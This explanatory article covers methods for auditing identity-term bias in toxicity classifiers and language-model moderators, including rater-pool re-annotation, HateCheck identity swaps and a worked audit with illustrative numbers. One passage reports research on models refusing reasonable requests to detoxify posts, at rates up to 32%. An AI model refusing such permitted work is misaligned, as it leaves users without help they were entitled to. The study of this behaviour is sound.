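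### Three pools of raters

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, had 25,500 of the comments labelled again. A third mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people, and a third neither. A contractor recruited three pools of US raters aged 18 to 35. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and the control pool as neither. Five raters from each pool labelled every comment, which produced 382,500 annotations.

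On average, the pools differed little. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool. If LGBTQ raters called 10% of comments toxic, that ratio would mean about 9.6% for the control pool. The control pool's odds were 0.986 times those of the African American pool, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The differences were larger for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.820 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.714 times those of the African American pool. African American raters were slightly less likely than the control pool to see an insult.

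These ratios may understate the effect of group membership, because they seem to cover all 25,500 comments, only a third of which mention the group in question. The raters had also passed a 50-question test and received explanations of their mistakes, which may have taught all three pools the same standard. However, the significance tests may overstate the evidence for an effect. Their few degrees of freedom suggest that the statistical model didn't group ratings by person, although ratings from the same person tend to be alike.

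Averages across comments can also hide disagreements that cancel out. On a four-point scale, the average ratings from the African American and control pools differed by at least 1 point for 12.4% of comments, and those from the LGBTQ and control pools for 12.5%. Some of these differences are due to chance. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average ratings from two sets of five raters in the same pool will differ this much about 11% of the time. The public dataset includes the individual ratings, so anyone can calculate how much disagreement to expect from chance.

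The disputed comments suggest that the control pool was more likely than the African American or LGBTQ pool to consider a disputed comment toxic. The reported figures are 7.2% for the control pool and 4.5% for the African American pool. Goyal and colleagues describe these as shares of the disputed comments, but that can't be right, because pools can differ by a full point only if at least one of them rates the comment as unsure or worse. The figures fit as shares of all comments, which would mean that the control pool considered about 58% of the disputed comments toxic and the African American pool about 36%. For the control and LGBTQ pools, the shares are 53% and 42%.

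Individual comments show errors in both directions. Four of five control raters, but no LGBTQ raters, called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic. All five LGBTQ raters, but no control raters, called toxic a comment that described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour. Both comments come from the 100 with the largest differences, so they don't show how common such disagreements are.

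### Mixed effects on classifiers

Goyal and colleagues then trained one BERT classifier on each pool's labels and calculated its AUC on three test sets.

| Test set | Control labels | LGBTQ labels | African American labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The classifier trained on LGBTQ raters' labels did best on the first two test sets and worst on the third, Civil Comments. General raters labeled the Civil Comments test set, so the classifier's low AUC there could mean that it is less accurate or that it has learned to score comments differently from those raters.

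The results for individual terms were also mixed. The classifier trained on African American raters' labels had a higher BPSN AUC than the control classifier for "muslim" but a lower one for "gay" (0.81) and "queer" (0.56). The classifier trained on LGBTQ raters' labels did better than the control on "queer" (0.90), "homosexual" (0.96) and "muslim" (0.98), and slightly better on "gay" (0.89).

Expertise about one's own group could explain the results for "gay" and "queer", but not why both specialised pools improved "muslim", although neither was recruited for knowledge of Islam. Chance is another plausible explanation. Goyal and colleagues describe only one classifier per pool, whereas Dixon and colleagues trained each of theirs ten times because results vary between runs. "Queer" is also so rare in Civil Comments that a few dozen labels could have determined its score. Training several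 classifiers on each pool's labels would show which differences persist.

### Designing a targeted re-annotation

To estimate how often the labels for a term are wrong, an auditor should start by relabeling a random sample of the comments containing it. For "gay", a sample of 400 comments would give a margin of error of at most 5 percentage points. For "bisexual", the auditor can relabel all 110 comments. Only two comments contain "nonbinary", which is too few however many raters label them, so the auditor needs another source of text.

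Relabeling only the doubtful cases exaggerates the effect. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) deliberately uses posts that a member of the targeted group would plausibly read differently, so it describes its results as an upper bound for ordinary posts. Relabeling only comments with high toxicity scores has a similar problem, and it also misses attacks that the classifier scored low.

An auditor can still include extra high-scoring comments if the calculation weights them correctly. Suppose 10% of the comments with a term score above 0.6, and the auditor relabels 200 from above that score and 200 from below. If the new raters change 40% of the labels in the first set and 4% in the second, the simple average is 22%. The estimate for all comments with the term is

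0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 4% = 7.6%.

Goyal and colleagues limited how much toxic text raters saw by taking only 30% of their comments from those that Perspective scored above 0.6. That share is probably still higher than in the full dataset, so their percentages need similar weighting before anyone applies them to ordinary comments.

New labels also differ from old ones by chance. A comment that 40% of all raters would call toxic has a 52% chance of a toxic label with four raters, since two votes are enough. With five new raters from the same population, the chance falls to 32%, because the comment now needs three votes. If an auditor selects such comments for their toxic labels, about two thirds will become non-toxic on relabelling, even though the new raters are no better informed. A control pool should therefore relabel the same comments with the same number of raters.

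The auditor also needs a random sample of comments that mention no group, in case one pool of raters is more lenient overall. Suppose the control pool calls 25% of comments with "bisexual" toxic and bisexual raters call 10% toxic. If the two pools call 17% and 12% of the comments that mention no group toxic, general leniency accounts for about 5 of the 15 points, and the other 10 are specific to comments with the term.

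Five raters per comment may be too few. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examines how to balance the number of raters against the number of comments to make statistical tests reliable. For a toxicity dataset, the best number of raters per comment was 9 when the analysis ignored each rater's behaviour across comments, and 20 when it assumed that separate sets of raters worked on separate batches. Having 20 raters from each of two pools label each of 400 comments would take 16,000 ratings, far fewer than Goyal and colleagues collected. The work should be spread over many people, because if the same 20 raters label every comment, the sample includes only 20 people.

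The order of questions can matter too. Goyal and colleagues told raters that they were assigned to pools by identity, which may have made some of them think about their identity while rating. In the control arm of *Activating the Annotator*, people disclose their identity only after labelling. This order is easy to copy if a recruiter already knows who belongs to which group.

### Agreement within and between pools

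A difference between two pools means more if the members of each pool agree with one another. Raw agreement is a poor measure because most comments are harmless. If two raters each call 20% of comments toxic at random, they will agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two raters actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/0.32, or about 0.38.

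*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of how people label emotions in African American English, calculates kappa separately for pairs of insiders, pairs of outsiders and mixed pairs. The same method suits toxicity labels. If insiders agree with each other much more than with outsiders, they probably share knowledge that outsiders lack. If all three values are similar, group membership explains little of the disagreement. Overall kappa in that study was only 0.32, so an auditor should expect considerable disagreement whichever raters take part.

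Other research does find that group membership matters. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that raters' ethnicity and gender consistently help explain polarised toxicity and hate speech labels. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did. Pooling the ratings of members of all groups could make these differences cancel out.

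### Can a pool speak for a group?

Chance and colleagues object that comparing insiders with outsiders treats all insiders as if they experienced hate in the same way. In the LGBTQ pool, for example, a gay man may have no special insight into a comment about bisexual women. Goyal and colleagues also placed people who were both African American and LGBTQ in only one of the two pools, and recruited nobody over 35, though older people may feel differently about a word like "queer".

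Group members may also be biased when they rate comments about their own group. In *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025), supporters and opponents of vaccination flagged 55.3% of abusive comments aimed at their own side and 49.4% of those aimed at the other. They also flagged 2.8% of comments that merely criticized their own side and 0.4% of those that criticized the other. Whether a comment was abusive or merely critical therefore affected flagging much more than which side it targeted. Vaccine opinions are not a demographic identity, but similar loyalties could affect raters who judge comments about their own religion or ethnicity.

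Because of this objection, the auditor shouldn't present a pool's average as the group's verdict. It is still a weak reason to keep the original labels, since a general pool represents the group even less well and often includes none of its members. The auditor can publish the full range of ratings and recruit more narrowly, for instance by having bisexual raters label comments that contain "bisexual". Raters can also state how relevant their own experience was to each comment, as they do in *Activating the Annotator*. If bisexual raters split evenly over a comment, a score near 0.5 may be correct, and the auditor shouldn't count it as too high or too low.

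### Repeating these studies after Perspective

Borkan and colleagues could name the two versions of Perspective they compared, but most later researchers couldn't. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 241 papers that use or study the service, reports that Jigsaw retrained its models without public version numbers and didn't announce every update.

Perspective's updates could change results a great deal. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored about 99,000 prompts that Perspective had first scored before September 2020. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper reports 49%). They also rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a benchmark then less than a year old. The toxicity results changed for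 13 models, which altered the rank of 24, and one model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

If someone repeats a re-annotation study and finds a smaller gap between Perspective's scores and a group's ratings, that may be because the raters changed or because Jigsaw updated the model. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend recording the date of every score and regularly rescoring a fixed set of texts. If the scores for that set change, earlier and later results aren't comparable.

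Nobody will be able to rescore texts with Perspective after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped processing access requests in February, so only existing users can still run tests. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including Civil Comments, HateCheck and the Dixon templates. They collected the scores between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and recorded the time of each query, because the service doesn't show which version produced a score.

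Researchers can use the archive to recruit new raters for old comments and compare their labels with Perspective's final scores. They should check each comment's length, because Perspective scored only the first 501 characters, while raters may have reacted to later text. But nobody will be able to score new sentences, so any invented word, dialect rewrite or identity term missing from the archive will remain untested.

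For new studies, Hartmann and colleagues recommend models with public weights and clear version numbers, which anyone can keep and run again. Detoxify has public weights, but its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, including Civil Comments. An auditor who tests Detoxify on Civil Comments must exclude the comments it was trained on. Otherwise, the model may reproduce the labels that the new raters are meant to check.

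## Language models as classifiers when only the group's name changes

A website that loses access to Perspective can use a general-purpose language model instead, since these models can label comments from a short instruction. Because outsiders can't count the identity terms in such a model's training data, they can test it with an identity swap, changing only the group's name in a sentence and comparing the model's answers. Wang and Song did this with four current models in September 2026.

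### From sentence pairs to HateCheck

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) made identity swaps a standard measurement with *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. Their toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 98% and "Some people are straight" 2%. They measured a classifier's sensitivity as the average absolute difference between a comment's score and the scores of its swapped versions. If a comment scores 0.2 and two swapped versions score 0.3 and 0.6, the average difference is (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.25.

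A classifier is sometimes right to score two sentences differently when only the group's name changes. "That's so gay" should score higher than "That's so straight" because only the first is a common insult. Garg and colleagues expected more of these asymmetric pairs among toxic comments. A comment may be toxic only because it repeats a stereotype about one group, and the same words about another group may be harmless. They therefore concentrated on non-toxic comments.

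For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) had people label every version of a sentence separately, so their test set can also reveal attacks that a classifier misses. After interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, they wrote 29 kinds of test. Some use threats or misspelled abuse, and others use harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". Five trained annotators labelled each of 3,901 sentences, and at least four agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of them. The researchers removed the other sentences and everything made from the same templates, which left 3,728.

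HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members because they belong to it. This is narrower than toxicity, since an insult to an individual may be toxic without being hate speech.

Wang and Song used the 421 HateCheck templates that exist for all seven of its groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these, 325 are hateful and 96 are not.

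### Excess error within a template

The four models were DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Each had to label a sentence as hateful or non-hateful, state its confidence and give a short reason. On all of HateCheck, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful sentences) was between 0.953 and 0.966. All four would count as good classifiers by the usual standard.

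To compare groups, Wang and Song calculated each group's excess error:

excess error = average over templates of [e − (errors on the other six versions)/6],

where e is 1 if the model gets the group's version wrong and 0 if it gets it right. They did this separately for hateful templates, where an error is a miss, and for harmless ones, where it is a false alarm.

For example, Hy4 missed "I really can't stand women like you" but caught the same sentence about trans people. If it also caught the other five versions, the template would add 1 − 0 = 1 to the total for women and 0 − 1/6 = −0.17 to the total for each other group. If Hy4 had missed the version about immigrants too, the template would add 1 − 1/6 = 0.83 to the totals for women and immigrants, and 0 − 2/6 = −0.33 to the total for each of the other five groups.

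The seven excess-error values for a template always sum to zero, so they can only compare groups. A model that gets all seven versions wrong has no excess error for any of them. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quote hate in order to condemn it. This is a serious fault in a moderation tool, but excess error barely reflects it because the errors were spread evenly across groups.

### Where the false positive gap comes from

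Differences between HateCheck's statements about each group could explain much of GLM's apparent bias against Black people. GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about them and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But HateCheck's 81 harmless uses of reclaimed slurs are all about Black people, gay people or women. These are much harder to judge than a sentence like "I live with two Muslims" because their offensiveness depends on the speaker. Eight of GLM's 13 errors on statements about Black people were reclaimed slurs.

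On the 96 harmless templates that all groups share, GLM's excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Reclaimed slurs can't explain this remaining excess, because the shared templates don't contain any, although Wang and Song attribute it to them too. The interval excludes zero, so GLM may be slightly more likely to flag harmless statements about Black people.

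The evidence for this is weak. Without the reclaimed slurs, five of the 13 errors are left, so the excess comes from at most five statements. There are 56 such intervals (seven groups, four models and two kinds of error), and a few of them could exclude zero by chance even if the models treated every group alike.

### Missed hate against women

For hateful statements, the gap remains even when the wording is the same. The second column shows the number of templates for which a model's label depended on the group, inferred from the published percentages.

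| Model | Templates where the label depended on the group | Of these, version about women missed | Excess misses for women, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 34 | 30 | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) |
| DeepSeek | 20 | 16 | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) |
| GLM | 7 | 6 | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) |
| MiniMax | 3 | 2 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) |

Hy4's 30 misses are 9.2% of the 325 hateful templates, compared with an average of about 0.9% for the other six groups, which gives the excess of 8.3 points. Most of the misses for those six groups were statements about immigrants, who had an excess of 2.9 points (1.0 to 5.1).

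The interval for Hy4 is probably too narrow. Across the whole test set, Hy4 missed 32 hateful statements about women, nine of which were misspelled or otherwise altered sentences. It tended to misclassify both an original sentence and its altered version (a correlation of 0.55), so the 30 templates contain fewer than 30 independent failures. But the misses come from 13 of HateCheck's 29 kinds of test, so no single phrase is responsible for them.

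Having moderators review only the cases a model is unsure about wouldn't solve the problem, because the models were about as confident in their errors on women as in their errors on other groups.

Older classifiers had a similar weakness. Röttger and colleagues trained BERT on the 2017 tweets that Sap and colleagues later examined for dialect bias. This classifier labelled 34.9% of the 421 sentences about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other groups. A second BERT classifier, trained on the 2018 tweets, got 52.3% right for women and 37.1% for disabled people. Both classifiers had the same architecture, so the training data probably explain most of the difference. Perspective was right about 80% of the time for every group, so the gap for women isn't inevitable.

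All four of Wang and Song's models come from Chinese developers, and the results may not carry over to the leading American models.

### Adding a definition

The short instruction didn't define hate speech, so the models may have used their own definitions. Wang and Song therefore repeated the test with HateCheck's definition in the prompt. That definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the excess for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points in Hy4, from 4.4 to 2.6 in DeepSeek and from 1.6 to 1.5 in GLM.

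None of these changes was statistically significant, and the definition didn't close the gap in any of the three models. It could still help, because the interval for DeepSeek's change runs from a reduction of 4.1 points to an increase of 0.5.

The definition had a clearer effect on the results for immigrants, and a harmful one. It includes national or ethnic origin but not immigration status. With the definition in the prompt, Hy4 missed 13 hateful statements about immigrants that it had caught before, and its output cited the absence of immigrants from the definition as the reason. Its excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Anyone who writes a definition for a language model should therefore check how the model classifies statements about groups the definition leaves out.

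### Is rarity to blame?

Word rarity is unlikely to explain the gap for women. The models missed more attacks on women than on trans people or disabled people, although "women" is almost certainly much more common in their training text than either of those terms. If rarity were the cause, they should have missed fewer attacks on women. This is an inference, since Wang and Song didn't measure word frequency.

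The results for immigrants also count against a simple frequency explanation. The excess more than doubled when the prompt contained a definition, even though the frequency of "immigrants" in Hy4's training data was unchanged. At least in that case, the model's errors depended on which groups it treated as protected.

A model might miss hateful text partly because the group's name is a common word. People write about women in so many ordinary contexts that a model may connect the word "women" only weakly with hate, as may have happened with "big" and "giant" in the HolisticBias test. This would be label skew in reverse, since the model would have seen enough examples of the word but too small a share of hateful ones. Nobody has tested this on the four models.

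### What the models gave as reasons

The short reasons the models gave seem to offer a more direct explanation. Wang and Song searched them for set phrases. When Hy4 missed a statement about women, 73% of its reasons described the statement as personal or denied that it targeted a group. When Hy4 correctly labelled other groups' versions of the same templates, only 4% of its reasons did so, and 85% mentioned a protected group or characteristic. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of a specific individual, but described the version about trans people as aversion to them as a group.

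This contrast appeared in 22 of Hy4's 30 templates, 9 of DeepSeek's 16 and 4 of GLM's 6. Wang and Song conclude that the models apply a different standard to women. However, they present the models' reasons as stated criteria and don't claim that the reasons show how the models arrived at their labels.

The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reason has to fit its label. A model that labels a sentence non-hateful is unlikely to say that it attacks a protected group. The prompt also listed the label before the reason, so a model may have generated the label first and then a reason to match. When Hy4 missed statements about immigrants, 60% of its reasons also denied that a group was the target or treated the statement as personal. A fairer test would compare reasons only between sentences with the same label.

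The models also didn't consistently follow the stated rule that personal abuse isn't hate speech. HateCheck labels "You are human garbage" non-hateful, in line with that rule, but all four models classified it as hateful. Of the 26 sentences that all four models got wrong, 24 were abuse of individuals or of targets that HateCheck doesn't count as protected. Hy4 also classified "Women are just so sickening" as non-hateful, though it mentions no individual.

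Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found such explanations unhelpful in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*. They asked GPT models why the models had flagged harmless comments and got generic answers about people who want to belittle others. Changing the sentence is a better test of a proposed cause. If the words "like you" make Hy4 treat an attack on women as personal, it should catch more of these attacks when an auditor removes those words.

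### Evidence from ordinary posts

HateCheck's sentences are short and explicit, averaging about nine words. In ordinary posts, the group and the wording vary together, so differences between groups are harder to interpret.

*Lost in Moderation*, the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, contains both kinds of evidence. In 2024 they tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Perspective. On existing datasets, the services were generally most accurate on content about women. The datasets contain different sentences about each group, and those about women may have been easier to classify, so this result may not contradict Wang and Song's. One exception was ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements, on which OpenAI's service was less accurate for content about women than for content about any of the other seven groups.

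In the same audit, Hartmann and colleagues swapped 34 neutral terms for minority groups with terms for the corresponding dominant group. They compared scores on 25,738 pairs of sentences from the Dixon templates and 9,190 from a dataset of real posts. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores in every service, by an average of 0.24 for "gay" and 0.05 for the broader group label. Terms for women and for Black people had small effects, and terms for Latino people often lowered the score.

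Swapping the group's name generally changed scores less in hateful sentences than in harmless ones. A score can't go above 1, so if the rest of a sentence already produces 0.95, the name can add at most 0.05. An auditor who averages hateful and harmless sentences together will therefore understate how much a term inflates the scores of harmless ones.

Raw error rates can also mislead for Google's service. Based on its false positives, Hartmann and colleagues expected terms for Muslims to raise the score a great deal in the swap test, but the terms didn't. The researchers suggest that the service reacted instead to related words such as "Islam", an effect that swapping "Muslim" alone can't detect.

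Unfamiliar names seem to have caused some misses. Two of the researchers reviewed 1,086 hateful texts that the services had missed, using estimates of how much each word contributed to the score. Depending on the service, 8% to 15% of the misses involved a paraphrase or an unusual name for the group. Rarity may therefore matter when attackers avoid a group's ordinary name, even if it doesn't explain why models miss attacks on "women".

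Models can also associate a group's name with a topic. Wang and colleagues found that about half of GPT-4o's false positives contained no offensive word. They then had three models describe who might have written a short harmless comment, and in what situation. The situations described involved debate, conspiracy and politics more for comments that a model had wrongly flagged than for those it had not flagged. The supposed writer's race and gender made little difference.

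One experiment tested whether the topic of a discussion affects the model's decision by adding openings that set the topic to 5,000 harmless comments. Compared with a neutral opening, one about politics raised the false positive rate by 0.3 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.6 for Llama 3.1 and 0.9 for GPT-3.5. An opening about Republicans raised it by 0.2 to 1.2 points, and one about Democrats by at most 0.4. These effects are small, the models are several generations old, and the experiment had no openings about race or gender. But the comments stayed the same, so the added words must have caused the change.

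A political topic may have had the opposite effect on Hy4. Hy4 did not flag a statement that allowing more immigrants into government would ruin the country, and described it as legitimate political commentary.

Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, studied a different kind of error, the refusal of reasonable requests. They asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts without the toxicity. Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and dataset. For each type of target, the researchers divided its share of the refused posts by its share of all posts. If 10% of all posts but 15% of refused posts target religion, the ratio is 1.5.

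The average ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology. It was lowest for gender and sex, at 0.81. This is weak evidence that models treat hate against women as less serious, because the category covers more than women, another language model assigned the categories, and refusing to rewrite a post isn't the same as rating it toxic. The posts also differed in more than their targets. Im and colleagues found that the refused posts had higher toxicity scores than average, so posts about religion may have been harsher than posts about gender.

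### What else changes with the name

An identity swap holds the rest of the sentence constant, but not everything about the name itself. It may also produce a sentence that nobody would write. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries. The post is still hateful with "Hispanics", but it hardly makes sense with "women", so a different label may be correct.

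The researchers tried to remove such cases automatically by keeping a swap only if GPT-2 assigned the new sentence at least as high a probability as the original. To check the method, they themselves judged which of two swaps better preserved a sentence's hatefulness and plausibility. Their choices matched GPT-2's 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A language model usually assigns a rare word a low probability in any sentence, so a likelihood filter will tend to reject swaps to rarer identity terms, such as from "gay" to "bisexual", even when they make sense. An auditor could instead compare the new term's probability in the test sentence with its average probability in neutral sentences, which would remove much of the effect of frequency.

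Grammar causes further problems outside English. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of filter on Dutch posts. The filter accepted adjectives with the wrong ending and allowed "coming out as female" to become "coming out as young". Swapping terms only within the same category and part of speech worked better, but still turned "speak Dutch" into "speak Latina". If a classifier gives such a sentence an unexpected score, the cause may be the odd wording rather than the group named.

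HateCheck largely avoids implausible sentences. Its annotators could mark a sentence as unrealistic, and no sentence got more than one such mark. But its templates have to suit all seven groups, so they leave out hate specific to one group, such as misogynistic stereotypes. The gap for women could be larger or smaller on sentences like these.

Even a natural swap of group names also changes the word's frequency, number of subwords and register, so the excess error for a term combines all of these effects. Invented words in the same slot would give a baseline for unfamiliarity, but HateCheck doesn't include any. Its templates also use only one ordinary name for each group, so the results can't show whether Hy4 would classify sentences about "girls" or "females" the same way as sentences about "women".

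The most serious difficulty for Wang and Song's result is that the group names aren't quite interchangeable. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, but "that trans person" draws attention to a characteristic the speaker could have left out. "I really am just going to murder that woman" may be a threat against someone who happens to be a woman. The version about a trans person suggests more strongly that being trans is the reason for the threat. GLM made this distinction, and some readers might too, although HateCheck labels both sentences as hateful.

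This can't explain general statements such as "Women are just so sickening", but it could account for some of the misses on "that woman", "these women" and "women like you". Running the same templates with "men", which HateCheck leaves out, would help show how many. If the models also miss attacks on "that man" and "these men", they are probably reacting to everyday words for people. If they catch them, the problem is more likely to be specific to women.

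## Auditing one high-scoring term with all the tests

An auditor who finds a term with a high toxicity score can run the tests one at a time, starting with the easiest, and record how much of the excess each one explains. This example uses illustrative numbers for "enby", an informal word for a nonbinary person that comes from the initials NB. A classifier gives "enby" an average score of 0.62 in 40 harmless templates, and 20 common identity terms average 0.20 in the same templates, which leaves an excess of 0.42 to explain.

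### Which common terms?

The 0.20 average depends on which terms the auditor lists. A list with many terms like "gay" and "Muslim", whose scores may be inflated, might average 0.33 and shrink the gap to 0.29. A list of words like "married" and "retired" might average 0.13 and widen the gap to 0.49.

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, show how much such choices can matter. They gathered 178 word lists that 18 influential papers had used to measure bias in text. In one test, they measured how close each of six lists of words for women came to unpleasant words in word vectors trained on book reviews. All six gave similar results for reviews of romance novels, but the results for history and biography varied widely. A researcher asking whether reviewers of one genre write about women more negatively could therefore find a large difference or none, depending on the list. van der Togt,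 Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote the code from scratch and found the same kind of variation.

Some lists also contain mistakes. Two lists of surnames, one meant to represent Black Americans and the other white Americans, both included "Harris" and "Robinson". Antoniak and Mimno recommend documenting the reasons for each list and comparing it with alternatives. They studied word vectors, but their advice applies equally to the lists of common terms and rare comparison words used to audit toxicity scores. If the gap for "enby" almost vanished with another reasonable list, the auditor should report that before trying to explain the gap.

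### From counts to human ratings

**Counts.** "Enby" appears in 12 of the classifier's 500,000 labelled training comments, and raters marked 2 of the 12 as toxic. The 95% interval for the toxic share is 5% to 45%. If 8% of all comments are toxic, these counts are consistent with either no label skew or a lot of it. They don't explain any of the 0.42 score, but they make rarity a plausible cause. If the word had appeared in 600 comments, 60% of them toxic, label skew would have been the leading explanation.

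**Confidence band.** The auditor subtracts the common terms' average from the score for "enby" in each template, then resamples whole templates. The resulting band runs from 0.37 to 0.47. This test doesn't account for any of the gap either, but it shows that the gap is unlikely to be due to the choice of templates. With only four templates, the band would be about 0.17 to 0.67. If the band had included zero, the auditor would have needed more templates before continuing.

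**Matched and invented words.** The auditor finds 30 real adjectives that are about as rare as "enby", also split into two subwords, and neither name a group nor insult anyone. Their average score is 0.38, so rarity and splitting account for 0.18 of the gap and leave 0.24 unexplained. An average of 0.22 would have meant that these two factors explained almost none of the gap, and 0.60 that they explained almost all of it.

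Invented words produce a similar result, with the 99 tested averaging 0.41. Three score at least 0.62, so an unfamiliar word would rank as high as "enby" about 4% of the time. If the real words had averaged 0.25 and the invented ones 0.55, the auditor should have relied on the real ones, because the classifier might react differently to meaningless strings than to rare words.

The match is only as good as the frequency estimates. Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that they couldn't observe how often their models had seen each name in pre-training, and these counts can't be observed for most classifiers either. So some of the remaining 0.24 may be due to rarity.

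**A synonym.** "Nonbinary" names the same people in a more standard register and scores 0.44. It would be wrong to credit register with the whole difference of 0.18, because "nonbinary" is also about 30 times as common as "enby". Words matched to "nonbinary" average 0.32. It therefore exceeds its controls by 0.12, while "enby" exceeds its own by 0.24. The difference of 0.12 provisionally belongs to register, and the other 0.12 affects both words. If "nonbinary" had scored no higher than its controls, the whole 0.24 would have been specific to "enby". If it had exceeded them by 0.24 as well, register would have explained nothing. (For a term that mostly occurs in dialect, the auditor would rewrite the whole sentence.)

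**Human ratings.** Sixty readers, half of them nonbinary, judge the sentences without seeing the scores. They call the "enby" sentences offensive 9% of the time, compared with 3% for both "nonbinary" and the common terms. If the score is supposed to be the share of readers who would object, the 6-point difference justifies 0.06 of the gap. Because readers find "nonbinary" no more offensive than the common terms, that 0.06 is subtracted from the 0.12 attributed to register, which leaves 0.06.

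The remaining 0.12 is still unexplained. "Nonbinary" has the same excess, so the likely causes are carry-over from related words such as "trans" or skewed labels in comments about gender minorities.

The ratings could have changed the conclusion drawn from the earlier tests. If 60% of readers had objected to "enby", a score of 0.62 would have been about right, even if the classifier had produced it because the word is rare. No single score would have been right if readers had accepted the word from nonbinary speakers but objected to it from others.

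### One regression for all the explanations

A regression can estimate these effects together:

score = template effect + b₁ × log₁₀(frequency) + b₂ × subwords + b₃ × register + b₄ × offence + term effect + error.

The template effect captures wording that raises or lowers the score for every term. Register is 1 for an informal or in-group word and 0 for a standard one, and offence is the share of readers who object. These illustrative coefficients fit the audit of "enby":

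| Predictor | Coefficient | "Enby" compared with common terms | Contribution to gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log frequency | −0.04 for each tenfold increase | 1,000 times rarer (−3) | 0.12 |
| Subwords | +0.06 for each extra subword | one more | 0.06 |
| Register | +0.06 for an informal word | informal | 0.06 |
| Offence | +1.00 | 6 points higher (+0.06) | 0.06 |
| Term effect | estimated for each term | | 0.12 |

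The coefficient for offence should be 1 if the score is the share of readers who object. A coefficient of 2 would mean that the scores exaggerate differences in offensiveness, and a coefficient near 0 would mean that they barely reflect them. The first three coefficients should all be 0, because a word's rarity, spelling or style doesn't make a sentence more toxic when readers' reactions are the same.

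The term effect is the part of the score for "enby" that the other predictors don't explain. To estimate it, the auditor needs a mixed-effects model, which partially pools the term effects and so pulls each estimate towards zero. An ordinary regression with a separate constant for every term can't separate the term effect from the effects of frequency, subwords and register, because those three never vary within a term. If the true term effects have a standard deviation of 0.08, the 40 templates are enough to keep the estimate for "enby" at about 0.11.

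*Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan, 2025) uses a model like this to measure gender bias, with random effects for templates and for words describing people. It also reports how much of the variation in scores gender explains. A reanalysis of an earlier test of 104 nouns found a statistically significant bias of about the original size, but gender explained only 6% of the variation.

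Their method gives less weight to sentences that a language model rates as improbable, so "She is a considerate person" counts nearly eight times as much as "She is a concerned person". In this audit, the weighting would penalise rare terms, as the likelihood filters for identity swaps do, and so reduce the influence of the sentences being tested. An auditor could instead weight each template by how natural it sounds with a common term.

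The regression also needs far more words than "enby" and 20 common terms. Most of its predictors vary only between words, so the sample should include rare words that are a single token, common words that the tokeniser splits, and offensive words of every frequency. Invented words are easier to keep as a separate check, because their frequency is zero and zero has no logarithm.

### Why the order of the steps matters

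Tokenizers usually split rare words into subwords. In Nayeem and Rafiei's name data, an increase of one standard deviation in log frequency nearly tripled the odds that a name was a single token. When predictors overlap like this, the analysis attributes the variation they both explain to whichever one is entered first.

For "enby", rarity and splitting together account for 0.18. Suppose that across all the words in the regression, a tenfold increase in frequency goes with 0.3 fewer subwords, and one extra subword goes with a frequency 1.5 powers of ten lower. Leaving the other predictors aside, a regression on frequency alone gives a coefficient of

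−0.04 + 0.06 × (−0.3) = −0.058.

Over three powers of ten, this attributes 0.17 to frequency and the remaining 0.01 to subwords. A regression on subwords alone gives 0.06 + (−0.04) × (−1.5) = 0.12, so 0.12 is attributed to subwords and the remaining 0.06 to frequency. The scores are the same in both cases, but frequency's share is almost three times as large when it is entered first.

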